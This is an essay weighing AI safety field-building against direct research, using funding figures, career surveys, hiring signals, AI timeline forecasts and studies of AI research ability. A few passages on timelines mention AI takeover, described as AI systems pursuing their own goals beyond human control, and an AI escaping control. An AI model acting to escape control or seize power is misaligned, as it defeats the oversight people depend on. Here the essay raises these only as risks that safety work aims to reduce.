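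The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest compiled by the grantmaking platform Manifund, reports that Coefficient said it committed $351 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2025, while its two most relevant funds list $409 million in grants. Field-building's share was around 40%, though the true figure may be somewhat lower because the capacity-building team also funds some work on other catastrophic risks.

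In Sempere and Trammell's model, the best shares of money and people can differ. Part of the gap here, though, comes from how funders classify their grants. A grant to MATS counts as field-building, but some of the money supports fellows while they do research. In *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, Open Philanthropy said it expected many of the grants to combine direct work with capacity-building. If half of the $150 million paid for research by trainees, field-building's share of the money would fall to about 20%.

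The balance may also have changed since 2025. Manifund reports that Coefficient has granted more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which mostly does direct work. That is an average of more than $35 million a year, nearly a quarter of what the capacity-building team granted in 2025.

### Bergal's claim about marginal hires

Bergal's argument is more about people than money. Bergal thinks that many marginal hires at places like Apollo, Redwood, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic's safety teams could found a field-building organisation or help set its strategy, and would do more good that way.

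This is a claim about both what these people can do and how valuable the work is. When Bergal put it to Buck Shlegeris of Redwood, he did not know how many of them could do the work, but thought that those who could should strongly consider it. Bergal says the work suits people who are entrepreneurial, socially skilled, good at operations or good at communicating. A laboratory that hires someone to run experiments may not have tested for any of these. Bergal could therefore be right about the value of the work even if few of these people are suited to it.

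Bergal's estimates of value rest only on intuition, some of it drawn from experience. In 2021 Bergal split the working week between technical grants and capacity-building grants, and came to think that the capacity-building team achieved several times as much, perhaps ten times. By 2026 Bergal thought the opportunities in technical safety looked significantly better, but still considered field-building massively underrated. Field-building's advantage apparently shrank a lot in those five years, so the comparison needs frequent checking.

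The Coefficient Giving letter suggests why it changed. By early 2025, more capable AI systems had made useful safety experiments easier, and a shortage of money and talent had replaced a lack of good research directions as the main obstacle. This makes both direct work and each new researcher more valuable, so by itself it doesn't favour either research or field-building.

### What the survey measured

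Bergal's main evidence that field-building works is the 2023 survey of career influences. Respondents included employees of AI companies, staff of safety organisations and promising people early in their careers. Without being given suggested answers, 60% named a programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding among their top four influences.

Bergal acknowledges that the sample may be skewed. The team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through field-building organisations, and respondents knew which funder was asking. But even if a quarter of respondents came through such organisations and all of those named a funded programme, about 47% of the others would still have named one. The survey is therefore decent evidence that programmes influenced many careers, unless respondents greatly exaggerated to please the funder.

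The survey is much weaker evidence about how many people the programmes added to the field, because a programme can speed up a decision that someone would have made anyway. Julian Hazell, who worked on AI governance at Coefficient and supports Bergal's view, received a career grant from Coefficient and took part in a fellowship at GovAI, a research organisation. He thinks he would probably have entered AI governance anyway, but that the two programmes made him useful much sooner. The survey can't distinguish a career like his from one that wouldn't have happened without a programme.

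The survey also missed people who tried a programme and lost interest, and it didn't compare results with costs. Most of the influences it recorded date from 2020 to 2022, when the field was smaller and programmes could find recruits more easily. With diminishing returns, even an accurate average from those years would overstate what the next programme can achieve.

80,000 Hours cites the same survey as evidence that field-building works. Because Bergal's team funds 80,000 Hours and Bergal gave feedback on a draft, the two endorsements should count as roughly one.

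### Who agrees, and what they have at stake

Hazell would move "a decent number" of people from research and policy into capacity-building. His colleague Trevor Levin sees many projects that lack a founder or a couple of good hires. Bergal also quotes two other supporters, Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, who help lead Redwood. None of the four worked mainly on field-building. However, Bergal chose whom to ask, two of the four worked for field-building's largest funder, and Redwood receives money from that funder and hires people from MATS.

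80,000 Hours says leaders throughout the field told it that field-building is among the most impactful things to work on and that many people in direct roles should switch to it. It doesn't say how many leaders it spoke to or whether any disagreed.

People who fund or run programmes also see their results most closely, so their opinions deserve weight. Still, evidence of what people would give up for field-building would be more convincing. Someone could ask the heads of research organisations whether they would release their most recent hire to a field-building organisation, and how much money they would want in return. If a head agreed that field-building is underrated but refused to give up anyone, that would be some evidence that the marginal value of research is high.

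In his version of the argument, Greenblatt wants researchers to spend more of their own time on field-building. Nobody would have to change jobs, so a head count wouldn't show the change. If each of the 600 technical FTEs in McAleese's count gave field-building two more hours a week, the field would gain the equivalent of 30 full-time field-builders, more than the whole staff of MATS in that count. These researchers could also supervise newcomers, which is the help the programmes find hardest to get. But the field would lose 5% of its technical work, including some by its best researchers.

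### The objection that some field-building does harm

In the discussion of Bergal's essay, Habryka argued that most capacity-building undermines what the best of it has achieved, and he was willing to register predictions about which kinds will turn out badly. If he is right, a single share for all capacity-building is a poor target.

Suppose direct work produces one unit of good per dollar, while half of the field-building budget produces three units of good per dollar and the other half does two units of harm. A funder would do far better to close the harmful half of field-building and expand the rest than to move money to direct work. But a funder who looked only at averages would move the money, because the two halves of field-building together average only half a unit of good per dollar.

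People disagree about which field-building work helps and which does harm. According to 80,000 Hours, some critics think the field has sped up AI by advertising AI's economic potential, or made political cooperation harder by associating AI safety with liberal politics. 80,000 Hours recommends that critics build up the kinds of work they believe in. Bergal thinks people should judge individual programmes and the groups they reach. Neither answer helps a funder choose between critics who favour opposite kinds of work.

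### What hiring can reveal

If the field had too few field-builders, organisations doing direct work should struggle to find good recruits. Several reports from 2026 describe something like this, but they also describe large numbers of applicants.

IAPS, a policy research organisation, received thousands of applications for one round of its three-month fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run it. Kairos designed its Pathfinder Fellowship to help people build university groups, yet most participants have gone on to seek research roles. 80,000 Hours reports both cases and cites an estimate by Kairos and Constellation that about 2,000 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, compared with about 300 in other fellowships.

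*New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next?* (2026) draws on 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with organisation leaders and recruitment specialists. One organisation received 670 applications for a special-projects job. Interviewees also described jobs that stayed open for months. MATS Research found in its interviews that organisations without enough senior staff to supervise beginners become extremely selective and hire mostly people who can work alone from the start.

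Each of these signals could appear whether the field was doing too little field-building or too much. The table lists what else one would expect to see in each case.

| Signal | If there is too little field-building | If there is too much | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of applicants for one junior job | Few of them can do the work | Many can do the work, but there are not enough jobs | AI makes applying cheap; the same people apply everywhere |
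| Senior jobs open for months | Few experienced people know about the field | Experienced staff have left direct work to run programmes | Slow, cautious hiring; higher pay at AI companies |
| Too few mentors | Earlier cohorts were too small to produce enough senior people | Programmes admit more beginners than researchers can supervise | Any fast-growing field has few veterans |
| Few qualified applicants for field-building jobs | Suitable people stay in research out of habit or for status | Programmes have already hired most suitable people | Lower pay; experience that counts for little elsewhere |
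| 2,000 research fellows and 300 others | Nearly all the fellows soon find useful work | Many fellows find no job or mentor | Research is easier to teach in a fellowship; organisations can hire other staff from outside |

The number of applicants is the least useful evidence. One recruiter quoted in *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next?* met candidates who could not talk about the experience on their own CVs, but another hiring manager regularly found at least 20 people per round who seemed qualified to go further. Further recruitment does little for an organisation that already has 20 good candidates for one job, though an organisation that finds none might gain a lot from it. The number of applicants who pass a fair test of the work would be more useful.

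Long vacancies are also ambiguous. One senior interviewee went through eight stages over eight months, including eight hours of work tests, for a job managing a small team. Others met employers who said they would rather leave a post empty than risk a bad hire. More applicants would only lengthen these processes. But most of the professionals came to the interviewers through an earlier article about the same problem, so people with frustrating experiences were probably overrepresented.

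Fast growth almost automatically creates a shortage of mentors. If a field grows by 25% a year and nobody leaves, about half its members have joined in the past three years, however the field has divided its effort. The shortage still matters for the next decision. Each extra beginner takes some of a senior researcher's time, so a programme that only admits more beginners makes the shortage worse. A programme that trains research managers eases it.

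At McAleese's growth rates, the field adds about 280 full-time jobs a year, or one for every seven of the 2,000 research fellows in 2026. If the field is twice as large as he counted and grows at the same rates, it adds one for every three or four. The shortfall is smaller than these ratios imply, since some people complete more than one fellowship, others replace staff who leave, and new funding may create jobs faster than before. But the number of jobs would have to grow much faster than it did up to 2025 for most of the fellows to find one.

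This is the best evidence in the table that one kind of field-building, training junior researchers, may already be too large. MATS's record partly counts against this, since most of its alumni have found work in safety or security. But MATS is unusually selective, and less prestigious programmes may have more trouble placing people. The most useful figure would be the share of each fellowship's participants who have a job in the field a year later, tracked over several years. If that share falls as the fellowships grow, the field is training too many people for the jobs it has.

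### Why field-building jobs attract few good applicants

The shortage of qualified field-builders fits Bergal's view best, but it also has an economic explanation. 80,000 Hours says that the typical field-building job pays less than the typical technical one and that employers outside AI safety value it less. People also find it easier to move from direct work into field-building than to move back. A researcher might therefore sensibly turn down a field-building job even if they agree that it is more useful.

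If an employer cannot fill a job, too few people want it at the salary offered. With a few hundred thousand dollars more, IAPS might have had a choice of candidates. Coefficient was considering raising its own pay to compete better with AI companies, where some of its candidates could earn millions of dollars a year. In its 2025 letter, it said it expected to support other safety organisations in raising theirs.

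One commenter on Bergal's essay proposed a cheaper remedy for the risk. A funder would promise chosen people $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years if their attempt at field-building failed and they could not find another decent job. The commenter expected most of them to find work within months, so the promise would cost little. At $5,000 a month, supporting 20 people for half a year each would cost $600,000, or 0.4% of what Coefficient's capacity-building team gave away in 2025. The number of good people who then applied would help show whether fear of being stranded had been the obstacle or whether few people are suited to the work.

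### More money than people

The growth in funding strengthens the case for adding people of some kind. Manifund's figures for 13 funders add up to about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. These totals are rough because they count some money twice when funders give to one another, leave out two funders' 2025 figures, and include Coefficient's $1 billion for 2026, which also covers other catastrophic risks. But even if the 2026 total were a third too high, funding would have more than doubled in a year, while McAleese found that the workforce was growing by 20–30% a year.

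When money becomes plentiful and people stay scarce, each additional capable person becomes more valuable. One commenter on Bergal's essay made this argument about the large donations expected from people at Anthropic. EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of donors, acted on a similar forecast in 2026 when it set up the Transformative AI Fund. EA Funds expects donations to rise sharply soon and thinks too few organisations exist to use them.

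If the field lacks organisations, it needs founders first. In September 2026 Coefficient launched Project Tailwind, which invites people to start AI safety organisations and offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million. A founder who hires 50 researchers could put more of this money to use than a course that sends 50 more applicants to existing employers, provided that 50 good researchers are available. That is plausible, given the queue of fellows waiting for jobs. Mentors would still be scarce, because a new organisation needs senior staff and will probably take them from older ones.

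Grantmakers' time is another limit. Coefficient can increase its grants to existing organisations or help to create new ones, but the same few people do both. The 2025 letter says that new organisations need far more work per dollar at first but can absorb more money later, so it warns that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026. One more grantmaker could allow several direct-work projects to be funded. 80,000 Hours counts grantmaking as field-building, so this is an argument for a larger field-building share, but it has little to do with recruiting students.

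### Generalists and researchers

Much of the 2026 discussion was about which people the field lacks. Many writers say it lacks generalists, meaning people who manage projects, run organisations, organise events or support researchers. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) describes research managers as a substantial bottleneck. Research managers need management experience, good interpersonal skills and some familiarity with safety research, but they don't have to be great researchers. Many people who would be good at the job prefer to do research themselves.

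MATS Research also found growing demand for what it calls Amplifiers, people who support research, coordinate projects between organisations and turn technical findings into action. Its interviewees expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years as AI takes over more routine work. They had already found that senior engineers benefit more from AI tools because they notice badly designed code. These are impressions from 23 interviews by an organisation that trains researchers, and MATS Research had not formally checked the accuracy of its 2024 report on the same subject.

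Research management counts as field-building under the definition used here because it makes direct workers more productive. Evidence of a shortage of managers therefore supports more field-building, but not more introductory courses. Someone who hears only that field-building is neglected might start another research fellowship and add to the part of the system that already has a queue.

The number of generalists a field needs depends on how many people they support. Suppose a research manager makes each researcher on a team 20% more productive. With eight researchers, the manager adds 1.6 researchers' worth of work, more than a ninth researcher would. With three, the manager adds only 0.6, and another researcher would add more. The break-even point is five. The 20% figure is invented, but the pattern explains how generalists can be the scarcest people at a large organisation and unnecessary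 at a small one.

The few interviews on the subject suggest that the shortage is uneven. *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* (2026) is based on eight interviews, mostly with people at field-building and governance organisations. One recruitment specialist said that about half of the roles they fill in a year are related to operations in AI safety. The leader of a small, established research organisation said that finding such staff was not one of its main challenges, and that it had solved its latest staffing problem through a referral. Personal connections were the most common route into these jobs, so an organisation with a good network may not notice a shortage that affects others.

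Shifting places between fellowships would change the mix of field-building without increasing the total. If programmes cut 200 of their 2,000 research places and added 200 in operations, management and communications, research training would shrink by a tenth and training in the other areas would grow by two thirds. This would help if the 200 research fellows who lost places were unlikely to find mentors or jobs anyway. But the new fellows could also struggle to find jobs, because the same interviews suggest that motivated junior generalists are already plentiful. The field lacks people with years of experience in management, policy or communications, which a three-month fellowship cannot provide.

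The field could instead recruit people who gained their experience elsewhere. The professionals interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next?* had worked for 15 years on average, in areas such as law, government and technology. Several had left stable, well-paid jobs to look for work in AI safety. But employers often could not tell what their experience was worth. One interviewee had spent about 15 years in senior digital product roles and met organisations that saw no way to use that experience.

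People disagree about how much training such people need. Several interviewees for *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety within weeks for most generalist jobs. A commenter who had run an AI safety group in Australia and New Zealand doubted this, except with a great deal of individual mentoring, and feared that people who never came to understand the field's strategic disagreements would be hard to promote. If a few weeks are enough, better hiring would bring the quickest gains, but if people need months of personal guidance, senior recruits will compete with junior researchers for the same mentors.

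Short paid trials would show how quickly experienced newcomers become useful. In one organisation's work trials, candidates with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly, while someone with a less obviously suitable background excelled. Some organisations told MATS Research that they would like four-week trials purely for hiring. These would let them assess four or five times as many people as the usual fellowships do, though each person would produce less research.

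## Does training new people still pay when time may be short?

As of late 2026, well-informed people's estimates of how much time is left differ by decades, so the same training programme can look excellent or worthless depending on whose estimate one believes.

### Forecasts from one year to several decades

In November 2026 Paul Christiano opened a series of lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", as Wells (2026) reported in *Driverless*. He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no longer stop them. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*) that the risk of a takeover within a year was about 10%. He put the chance of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything,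 at about one in three within a year if developers don't slow down. If that chance stayed the same every year, superintelligence would be more likely than not within two years.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. In April and May, the institute asked a panel about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, gave 2047. After factoring in the chance that it doesn't happen this century, the experts' figures imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

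Part of the gap comes from the question the panel answered. Its date is a poor estimate of when safety work stops mattering, because an AI system could escape control, or settle who controls the technology, well before it beats the best accountants and lawyers at their jobs. The panel may also have been slow to notice recent progress. Its median forecasts for the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 were between three and four hours. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached three hours and six minutes. Christiano's numbers, however, are one person's judgement, and the higher ones assume that nobody slows down.

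Other forecasts fall in between. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario AI 2027, has a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, according to Ord's *Broad Timelines*. But he sees more than a 10% chance that it comes after 2050. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier.

### Which programmes break even

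Horizons of two, five and 20 years roughly cover this range. For each horizon, the table shows the years of direct work gained per year of field-building, using the high and low estimates of BlueDot's effect and two training lags. It assumes, as before, that entrants are half as productive as the person who recruits them. Field-building passes the break-even rule when the figure is above 1.

| Entrants per staff-year | Training lag | Two-year horizon | Five-year horizon | 20-year horizon |
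|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | Six months | 2.2 | 6.5 | 28 |
| 2.9 | Three years | 0 | 2.9 | 25 |
| 0.3 | Six months | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| 0.3 | Three years | 0 | 0.3 | 2.6 |

With 20 years left, every version passes and the lag hardly matters. Even if 5% of entrants left the field each year, the lowest figure in the 20-year column would still be about 1.7. With five years left, whether a programme passes depends mostly on how many people would have joined the field anyway. With two years left, no programme with a three-year lag passes, however many people it attracts.

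MATS takes more work per person than an online course, since it uses senior researchers' time. By the earlier estimate, mentoring a cohort of 120 fellows takes the equivalent of 17 years of a newcomer's work. If each cohort also takes half a year from each of the 20 staff in McAleese's count, and their work is worth twice a newcomer's, the total is 37 years. About 90 of the fellows go into safety. With a six-month lag, MATS breaks even if it is responsible for 27% of those careers at a two-year horizon, 9% at five years and 2% at 20 years. Being responsible for 27% is a lot to expect of a programme whose fellows were mostly heading for the field already, but 9% seems within reach. This calculation leaves out the research that fellows do during the programme.

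Slower training routes lose the most value if time is short. A student who starts a five-year PhD now will finish in about 2031, although PhD students do research along the way. One participant in the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* thought short timelines weakened the case mainly for programmes aimed at high-school students. Another replied that even some high-school students do useful work within a year. Such cases exist, but a programme should plan for its typical participant, and nobody in the discussion said how long participants take on average to start doing useful work.

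### The objection that AI will overtake newcomers

A commenter on the same essay guessed that "maybe 50%" of people who begin serious work on AI safety in the next year will always lag behind the best AI systems at research. The commenter expected AI to outperform top experts in 2028 and would already give less priority to programmes for complete beginners.

Taken literally, the guess only halves the number of useful entrants, so the 2.2 in the table's first row falls to 1.1, which still passes. In a harsher version, everyone who trains for research stops being useful once AI can do their work better and more cheaply, even if the outcome is still open for another 18 years. If AI reaches that point in two years, the two-year column applies to them whatever the horizon.

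How soon it could happen depends on the part of research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI designs experiments and learns from the results. It used eight open-ended tasks in AI development, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI system wrote and ran the code. The model competed against 24 human experts, at least two per task. Every participant had the same coding system and the same limit of 40 hours on one processor. The paper compared each model with the best human attempt at each task.

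Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as those attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. It also cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts. The efficiency of the best models had doubled every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results, regardless of the time taken, had doubled only every 14.6 months. If both trends continue, by the time someone finishes a year of training, the best models will be 16 times as efficient as today's, but their results will be less than twice as good.

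The tasks had clear scores and quick feedback, which many safety problems lack. Jaffe and Sherburn put their efficiency trend into the AI Futures Project's model, which moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive because it assumes their eight tasks represent research at the leading companies.

Models have done worse at deciding what is worth researching. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had clear preferences. Claude Fable 5 agreed with those preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, and Baig and colleagues thought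 future ones could close the gap.

Two November studies from outside safety research support the same conclusion. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-generated proposals with the papers that researchers in four areas of computer science later published. The AI agents fell well short, more in turning broad directions into concrete approaches than in finding those directions. This method penalises original ideas that no human group pursued, so it may underrate the agents. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models produced better study designs than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

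Together these results suggest that people who learn to run experiments on problems chosen by others will lose their advantage first, if they haven't already, while people who can choose the problems should stay useful for longer. This is a problem for training programmes, because the judgement needed to choose problems usually comes with experience. Baig and colleagues recruited experienced researchers, but a recent graduate of a three-month course might do no better than Fable 5.

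Automation also lowers the value of some direct work. If AI can reproduce a 2027 experiment in an afternoon in 2029, the experiment was worth doing only if somebody needed the answer before then or learned something from it that changed later work. So the objection is a reason to avoid slow training, but it doesn't show that every researcher should do only direct research.

### What an extra person adds when AI does much of the work

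Defenders of capacity-building answered that newcomers don't need five years of research experience, particularly now that AI can fill gaps in their knowledge. If AI tools cut the time before a newcomer becomes useful from three years to one, someone with a five-year horizon would have four useful years instead of two. But the tools also help the people already in the field. If AI doubles everyone's output, newcomers produce more, but no more relative to the researcher who gave up a year to train them.

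Whether AI replaces newcomers or makes them more valuable depends on which is scarcer, people to direct AI agents or money to run them. If each person can direct ten agents, a field of 1,000 people can direct 10,000. If the field can afford 20,000 agents, half of them have nobody to direct them, and one more competent person puts ten to work. If it can afford only 5,000, the existing staff can direct them all, and a newcomer adds only their own labour. Once agents can direct other agents as well as people can, newcomers add little in either case, because a cheaper system can do their work too.

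The commenter who raised the objection expected the last case to arrive soon for people who know little about AI safety, because an agent could also manage a group of agents. On that view, a programme should teach people enough to notice when an agent has solved the wrong problem, and it would be a waste to teach them to code faster.

Another commenter rejected the focus on research. They thought people in AI safety do most of their good by helping others understand what is happening and what could reduce the risk, and by building tools that help companies or countries coordinate. The first commenter agreed that automation matters much less for policy and communications, but thought newcomers who can't contribute to research would struggle to find mentors and collaborators. The second commenter saw no problem if fewer of these newcomers ended up at AI companies.

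The agreement on policy seems right for the next few years. A legislator may want to question a person they trust and can hold responsible, even if an AI system could write a better briefing. The same goes for managers, whose work depends partly on relationships. However, this argument is based on how such jobs work, and there are no measurements to support it like those for research. It also doesn't support training every newcomer, since the field is mostly short of experienced managers and policy staff. Retraining a 40-year-old civil servant may take months, but turning a student into a senior civil servant takes longer than most of the timelines under discussion.

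### Donations from Anthropic's staff

More money could also make people who join the field soon more valuable. The commenter on Bergal's essay who expected large donations from people at Anthropic wanted field-building to start before the money arrived, because programmes take time to set up and their graduates recruit others.

Anthropic went public on 18 November 2026 at $83 a share. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that about half of its staff take part in a programme under which the company matches donated shares, up to three for one. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion, which would bring in some $53 billion in matches at a share price of $95. A separate company fund held shares worth about $74 billion a few days after the offering. The seven founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price,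 but those pledges aren't legally binding.

Little of this money can reach charities right away. Most shareholders can't sell for up to 180 days, until about mid-May 2027, and the founders may have to wait a year to sell most of their shares. Many employees will put shares into donor-advised funds, which give donors the tax benefit immediately but set no deadline for passing the money on to charities. The company has not announced a timetable for its own fund.

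It is also unclear how much will go to AI safety. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) describes global health and animal welfare charities that hope for a share. If a tenth of the $76 billion in staff pledges and matches went to AI safety over ten years, the field would receive $760 million a year, about two fifths of what Manifund expected funders to give in 2026. At $300,000 per person, that would pay for about 2,500 people, more than twice the whole workforce in McAleese's 2025 count. If 30% went to AI safety over five years, the field would receive about $4.6 billion a year, enough for about 15,000 people. Some of the money would buy computing power instead, but even $760 million a year would be hard to spend well with the present staff.

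Future money favours field-building because it makes future work more valuable compared with work today. Donations that arrive next summer can't support experiments run this winter, but someone who enters training now could be ready to use them. If more money makes a year of work in 2028 achieve twice as much as a year today, the return on training doubles, and the 0.7 in the table for a weak programme with a short lag and a five-year horizon would rise to 1.4.

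The same forecast affects donors. Kaufman usually gives away half of each year's income, but in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (jefftk, 2025) considered also drawing on savings, because money given before the wave of Anthropic donors would probably do much more good than money given after it. Training suits early money because it takes months, and a later donor can't make up that time by giving more.

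People who can distribute the money are already scarce. In May 2026 Coefficient Giving extended the deadline for its grantmaking jobs because too few people had applied, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches funders with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

The blogger Scott Alexander asked why charities couldn't hire some of the many bright young people who want grantmaking jobs. In a comment on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, he passed on Julian Hazell's answer that grantmakers need to be fairly senior, perhaps with six or more years of work experience. A student who starts now would reach that level in about 2032, long after the first donations. Recruiting experienced people from other fields is the only kind of field-building that could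 fill these jobs by the summer of 2027. Those grantmakers could then find more founders. Much of Coefficient's success with large new organisations has come from people outside its immediate network.

Funding for AI safety could also shrink. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, a set of notes for a strategy meeting, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported a 10% estimate from Claude but would have guessed higher. Chen suspected that the field's older funders also have much of their wealth in AI.

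A crash would probably also slow AI progress, leaving the field with more time but less money. Someone who trains people slowly, in case transformative AI comes late, therefore shouldn't count on Anthropic's donations to pay the trainees' salaries. If the outcome to which Christiano gives a one-in-three chance happens instead, superintelligence could arrive within months of the first large gifts. The argument from money is strongest if AI arrives between these extremes, late enough for the field to spend the donations but while AI companies are still doing well.

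### Planning for several horizons at once

People can plan without assuming that any one of these forecasts is true. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that because experts continue to disagree, everyone else should consider a wide range of dates plausible. His own 80% interval for the arrival of transformative AI runs from three to 100 years away, and he gives it about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years.

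Ord no longer thinks a book takes too long to be worth writing, though it needs about five years to have much effect, including the time to write and publish it. If there is only a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives first, the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. Ord includes training promising students among the projects that take years to produce results. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years, it remains the best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines.

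Planning for the median date can hide this value. Suppose, for illustration, that the horizon has a 30% chance of being two years, a 40% chance of being five and a 30% chance of being 20. The median is five years. A programme brings in 0.8 entrants per staff-year, each half as productive as the recruiter, after a three-year lag. At the median horizon each entrant has two useful years, so a year of field-building yields 0.8 years of direct work and isn't worth it. Averaged over the three cases, each entrant has 5.9 useful years:

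0.3 × 0 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 17 = 5.9

The return is then 2.4, and the programme looks like a clear success. Most of that value comes from the 20-year case, which someone planning only for the median case would ignore.

This average gives a year of work the same value in all three cases, although early work is probably more neglected. Ord says this difference sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. Suppose a year of work is worth 1 if the horizon is two years, 0.5 if it is five and 0.1 if it is 20. These weights apply to both the programme's output and the direct work given up.

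| Way of planning | Return with a six-month lag | Return with a three-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| For the median horizon | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| For the average of the three cases | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| For the average, with work worth more when time is short | 1.5 | 0.7 |

The fast programme passes under every set of weights, while the slow one passes only if work in the distant future counts as much as work today. The weights are invented, but anyone making this comparison has to choose some, even if they choose equal ones.

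The choice of method also changes the best overall split. In the opening section's example, a field of 1,000 people with a one-year lag would assign 400 to field-building if it planned for the median of these three horizons. With the plain average, it would assign all 1,000, leaving nobody to do research if only two years remained. With the weights, it would assign about 250.

Ord's advice concerns the whole portfolio, so individuals needn't divide their own time in these proportions. An experienced researcher might work on what would matter in 2028 while a university lecturer trains students who will be ready in 2033. Ord also expects the leading companies, the main technologies and the politics of AI to look very different by 2035. Training that takes years is therefore a poor way to teach the details of today's models, but a three-month fellowship can reasonably concentrate on them.

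He thinks the world at large does too little to prepare for AI arriving soon, but that people already working on AI risk may do too little to prepare for it arriving late. He isn't sure, because it is hard to see everything they are working on. Funders could answer part of the question from their own records. Coefficient, for example, could sort its capacity-building grants by the year each grant's trainees should start doing useful work.
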